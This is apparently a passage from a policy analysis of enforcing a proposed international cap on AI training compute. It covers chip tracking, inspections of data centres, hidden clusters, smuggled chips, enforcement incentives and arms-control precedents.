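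The MIRI agreement lets companies keep the models they already have. GPT-5 took about 66 times the compute that the cap allows, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right. A newcomer could match it only with much better methods, and the agreement restricts research into those. OpenAI and its present rivals could therefore keep selling their strongest models without fearing a new competitor. Open-weight models would limit what these companies could charge for weaker services, but not for abilities that no open model had reached when the agreement began.

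Miotti's treaty avoids this advantage for established companies by banning the possession and use of models above the cap. The companies would lose their strongest models, and the hospitals, schools and small businesses that rely on those models would lose them too.

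## Whether a low line can be enforced

Licences and caps work only if someone notices when a developer ignores them. Nobody can see a training run from outside the building, so inspectors would look for the chips it runs on. A low line makes their job harder because a developer needs fewer chips to cross it.

### From chips to operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many, 1.98 × 10^15, on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that a run uses half of this capacity, which they consider realistic but optimistic. One chip then performs:

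0.5 × 1.98 × 10^15 = 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Sixteen chips together perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Dividing the MIRI agreement's two main thresholds by this speed gives the time that 16 chips need to reach them:

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2 years

A cluster of 1,000 chips performs 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s and reaches 10^24 FLOP in just under 12 days, the same time a cluster of 100,000 chips takes to reach 10^26 FLOP.

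The last column of the table gives the drafters' own view of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in one year | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 3.1 × 10^27 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.1 × 10^26 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | Unclear |
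| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 5.0 × 10^23 | Probably not reliable |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 3.1 × 10^22 | No plan to look |

Enforcing a line below 10^22 FLOP would mean watching single chips. One H100 reaches 10^21 FLOP, where Miotti's regulation begins, in 12 days.

### The 16-chip rule

The MIRI agreement would require owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips at a site declared to the Technical Body. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A university department could keep two standard eight-chip servers in its basement, but adding a third would bring all three under the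 rule.

Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would give the Technical Body a register of its clusters and update it every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and then repair it.

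Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also jointly limit how many chips the world produces each year to keep any country from stockpiling enough for a sudden race.

Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites are doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell whether the work was legal, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Training with 2025 methods moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a site to permitted uses. This difference may shrink, because some newer training methods, as Erben and colleagues observe, rely heavily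 on the kind of computation models perform in ordinary use.

A low cap also gives inspectors at large sites very little time to catch a violation. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, but would need 12 days to reach 10^26. Occasional visits might catch the longer run in progress, but only continuous monitoring could catch the shorter one.

Chips might eventually do some of this monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing hardware controls robust enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years, and as of November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI co-wrote, proposes building compute limits and expiring licences into the hardware, alongside a global chip registry, checks on customers and export controls. It warns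 that the system is liable to collapse if any one of hardware controls, tracking or legal restrictions is missing, and acknowledges that the hardware controls are not ready. The MIRI agreement could start without them, but only with inspectors in data centres or the chips switched off.

### Why small clusters are hard to find

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. The transmission lines that supply that much power are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They also propose sending inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose electricity use could disguise a large data centre.

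Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. To find clusters that small, governments would have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians. They could also pose as buyers or sellers to catch people trading in unregistered chips.

An appendix to the agreement sets out a slower timetable than the 120 days in the main text. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend the next two years looking for the rest. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size needs to reach 10^24 FLOP: 28 hours for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16.

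The registration timetable fits the cap poorly for clusters just below each size threshold. A cluster of 99 chips could escape registration for two years and perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, six times the cap. The timetable's main advantage is that inspectors could bring most of the world's capacity under supervision within days, because a few large facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

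MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor 16 H100 chips, but points out that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it and might attract attention. This gives the cap some protection, but it doesn't help enforce the licensing band, since 16 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is also weak, because the same chips reach it in 73 days. Someone who downloaded a small open-weight model could exceed that limit on hardware the agreement lets them keep.

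### What a hidden cluster could achieve

Secretly training a model with 10^24 FLOP within a year would take 32 H100 chips, which cost about $1 million at 2025 prices. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 3,200 chips, at about $100 million. The drafters expect the smaller cluster to be difficult to find, and rate finding the larger one between "unclear" and probably fairly easy. By their assessment, governments could enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP with much more confidence than one of 10^24.

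A higher cap would not be safer, because it would not make secret training any harder. If intelligence services reliably find clusters of 10,000 chips but miss those of 1,000, a secret project could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^26. Under the higher cap, companies could legally exceed that amount, while under the lower one only a violator could train at that scale. If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, a violator who wanted results within a year would need about 32,000 chips, and inspectors would probably find them. If it begins at 10^25, neither cap would stop a determined government, but the lower one would still stop every company that obeys the law.

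A cap could be hard to sustain between rivals if secret training could far exceed it. American companies would have to stop at 10^24 FLOP while the US government suspected that a hidden Chinese laboratory was training with 30 times as much, and the Chinese government would have the same suspicion about the United States. Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement could collapse if the parties suspect each other of secret development. A higher cap would reduce this problem, because a small hidden cluster would give a cheating country no advantage over companies training openly.

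### The shrinking cluster

The size of cluster that inspectors need to find also depends on training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate to keep that capability equally far out of reach:

| Years after the agreement starts | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100-equivalents |
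|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.02 |

The limit falls below a single H100 after about two and a half years. After six years it would be about 22 trillion operations per second, which a good gaming graphics card can exceed. If progress were tenfold a year, the most likely rate according to Epoch AI's review, the limit would fall below one H100 in a little over 14 months.

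Governments might not need to lower the limit immediately. If a superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods available at the start, 16 chips running for two years could not train one until methods had become 1,000 times more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, that takes 6.3 years. But nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take.

Cheaper chips cause a separate problem, because hobbyists and small firms, whom the limit was never meant to affect, could eventually own a regulated cluster. If the price of computing kept falling by 30 percent a year, as in the study that Aguirre cites, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $170,000 after three years and $14,000 after ten.

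The drafters would address both problems by banning research into better training methods and chip designs. The 16-chip rule therefore depends on that ban, which is at least as hard to enforce.

### Chips that are already missing

Many chips would already be untracked when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, and each cluster could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

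Many of these chips are probably in commercial use, and their owners might declare them if the law required it and offered compensation. Chips also usually work for only a few years. But the drafters point out that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the world total. Tracking every new chip would therefore not make a large hidden stock harmless while it still worked.

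Software updates that report a chip's location could help, but owners could decline to install them. The drafters suggest bundling location reporting with security updates, which might persuade a business that needs a secure system to install it. They do not expect this to stop a government, because a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips.

Tracking purchases would also not catch a project that split its chips across several small sites. The agreement counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research on spreading training across sites, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

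### Local enforcement and countries that stay out

Below 1,000 chips, the agreement depends less on satellites and more on domestic authorities, who may not want to find a violation. In China, local officials benefit from economic growth and investment in their area, so they have sometimes protected companies from national rules. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government might similarly shield an AI company that it saw as a source of prestige.

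China's civil nuclear sector is a more encouraging comparison. Its two national agencies are competent and work alongside international inspectors, though neither agency is independent of the Communist Party. This suggests that technical competence and outside checks can make up for some lack of independence. But nuclear plants are large and few, so local officials can't easily hide one from the central government. The comparison therefore applies much better to a data centre with 100,000 chips than to a room with 100.

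The treaty would also fail if enough capable countries stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues hope access to chips would persuade other countries to join, since members could not sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them without special authorisation.

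The trade restrictions would affect much more than AI, because sales to non-members of any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better would also need authorisation, and that includes many ordinary computer chips. The restrictions would put strong pressure on a small country that imports its electronics. They would have less effect on a country that could make its own chips, and China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. As that industry improves, China would lose less by leaving the agreement.

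A member that decided to break the rules openly could expel the inspectors from its declared data centres and start training at once, with more chips than any secret project could collect. The drafters acknowledge that keeping chips in use leaves others little time to respond. They estimate that if governments destroyed the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this option because it would also end useful AI services.

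Their draft instead relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the hardware. They also mention technical options the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Such switches would discourage open violations, but each government would have to trust that its rival could not use them in an unrelated dispute.

### What European regulators could check

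Erben and colleagues examine verification under the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, where a provider might underreport a run's compute or not report the run at all.

For a declared run, a regulator could compare the developer's formula-based and hardware-based estimates, and check both against the electricity used. The study rates this as highly feasible, but the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly. It suggests treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. A provider that falsified its records consistently could still escape detection, because the regulator would have no direct access to the hardware. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors at declared sites would have that access and could check the records against what the chips did.

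Cloud companies' rental records could provide independent figures. A customer using tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for 12 days, which is much harder to tell apart from other uses. These records are also less useful as a check when the cloud company and the AI developer belong to the same business.

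To find undeclared runs, regulators could track where large clusters are and require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips using 16-bit numbers. The MIRI limit is more than 6,000 times lower. At the rental prices MIRI assumes, a customer check for runs of 10^22 FLOP would apply to anyone spending about $10,000 on training.

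About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not run such a system alone. Erben and colleagues suggest partnerships with other countries or a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for proof of compliance. A voluntary scheme could help honest developers show that they had obeyed a low line, but it would not find developers who had secretly crossed it.

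### The cost to private computing

Governments already place inspectors in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for continuous supervision of data centres.

Inspections could expose private information, because inspectors who repeat a data centre customer's computations need the customer's code and data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. The agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as those run by armed forces and intelligence agencies. This concession would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but would weaken supervision at the sites where a secret state project is most likely.

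Outside data centres, the draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of AI chips, but does not require them to register every chip. The drafters think that few powerful chips would remain unaccounted for once inspectors had catalogued the larger clusters, and they want to avoid monitoring ordinary computer users. Under the draft, authorities could still investigate a business because of its electricity use or its purchases of computer equipment.

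Enforcing a line at 10^20 FLOP would require far more surveillance, because a government would have to know what individual chips were doing in homes, offices and laboratories. The commenter who raised this case with MIRI argued that no plan should depend on enforcing such a line.

A cap at 10^24 FLOP could still prevent a superintelligence if training one takes 10^26 FLOP, though it would be useless if 10^20 were enough. The objection therefore does not defeat the cap, but it limits how much protection anyone should expect from a low line and is a reason to develop other defences.

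### Factories, inspections and informants

The best practical argument that a low line can be enforced is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three of its plants can produce the generation that most AI chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the finest patterns, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors could track new chips from these factories with little effect on other industries.

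Taiwan's disputed status would complicate this, since China might object to Taiwan signing the treaty as a state. The drafters point to the solution already used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

Controls on chip production become more effective over time, because untracked chips wear out while inspectors register each new one. They hinder large secret projects first, since a minor leak could supply a small cluster. For example, 32 diverted chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run within a year.

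The agreement would allow challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, and countries would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to approve the team. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so authorities could not use them to search for small clusters at random.

The voting rule is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, the two countries most likely to have a large secret project, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion and might lead to sanctions, but inspectors would still not know what was in the building. The drafters could fix this by denying a vote to the country under inspection.

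Whistleblowers could provide information that satellites and sales records miss. The agreement would protect them and their families from retaliation, offer asylum and cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people feared superintelligence. A secret project that employs hundreds of researchers and technicians would therefore risk exposure, but one with 32 chips might need only a few people, chosen for their loyalty.

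### How far arms control is a guide

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Like a compute cap, it used a number in place of a disputed judgement about which tests were dangerous. It shows that rivals can agree to such a limit, even on their most important weapons.

Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than training runs, however. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that another country can measure from its own territory. A training run sends out nothing that reveals its FLOP count, and 10^24 operations on a hidden cluster look much like any other computing. Even with seismology, the US-Soviet treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

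The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were difficult to detect. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty to support starting with large clusters and adding smaller ones as verification improves. It is also a precedent for a higher line, since its negotiators banned what they could check and left the rest for later. An advocate of a low line can answer that an undetected training run, unlike an underground test, might end the world.

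Arms control offers better precedents for supervising declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of designated former missile factories and weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. These systems show that a rival state will sometimes accept inspectors for years. But AI chips would be harder to monitor than missiles, which are bulky and have one purpose. The chips for a 10^24 FLOP run fit into a few servers and can either train a model or answer customers' questions, depending on the software.

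The drafters say that precedents show what governments can agree to, but don't show that the same measures would work for AI. Their standard for success is also much stricter than that of earlier treaties. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left it to do so. An AI agreement with the same record would have failed by the drafters' standard, because they believe a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.
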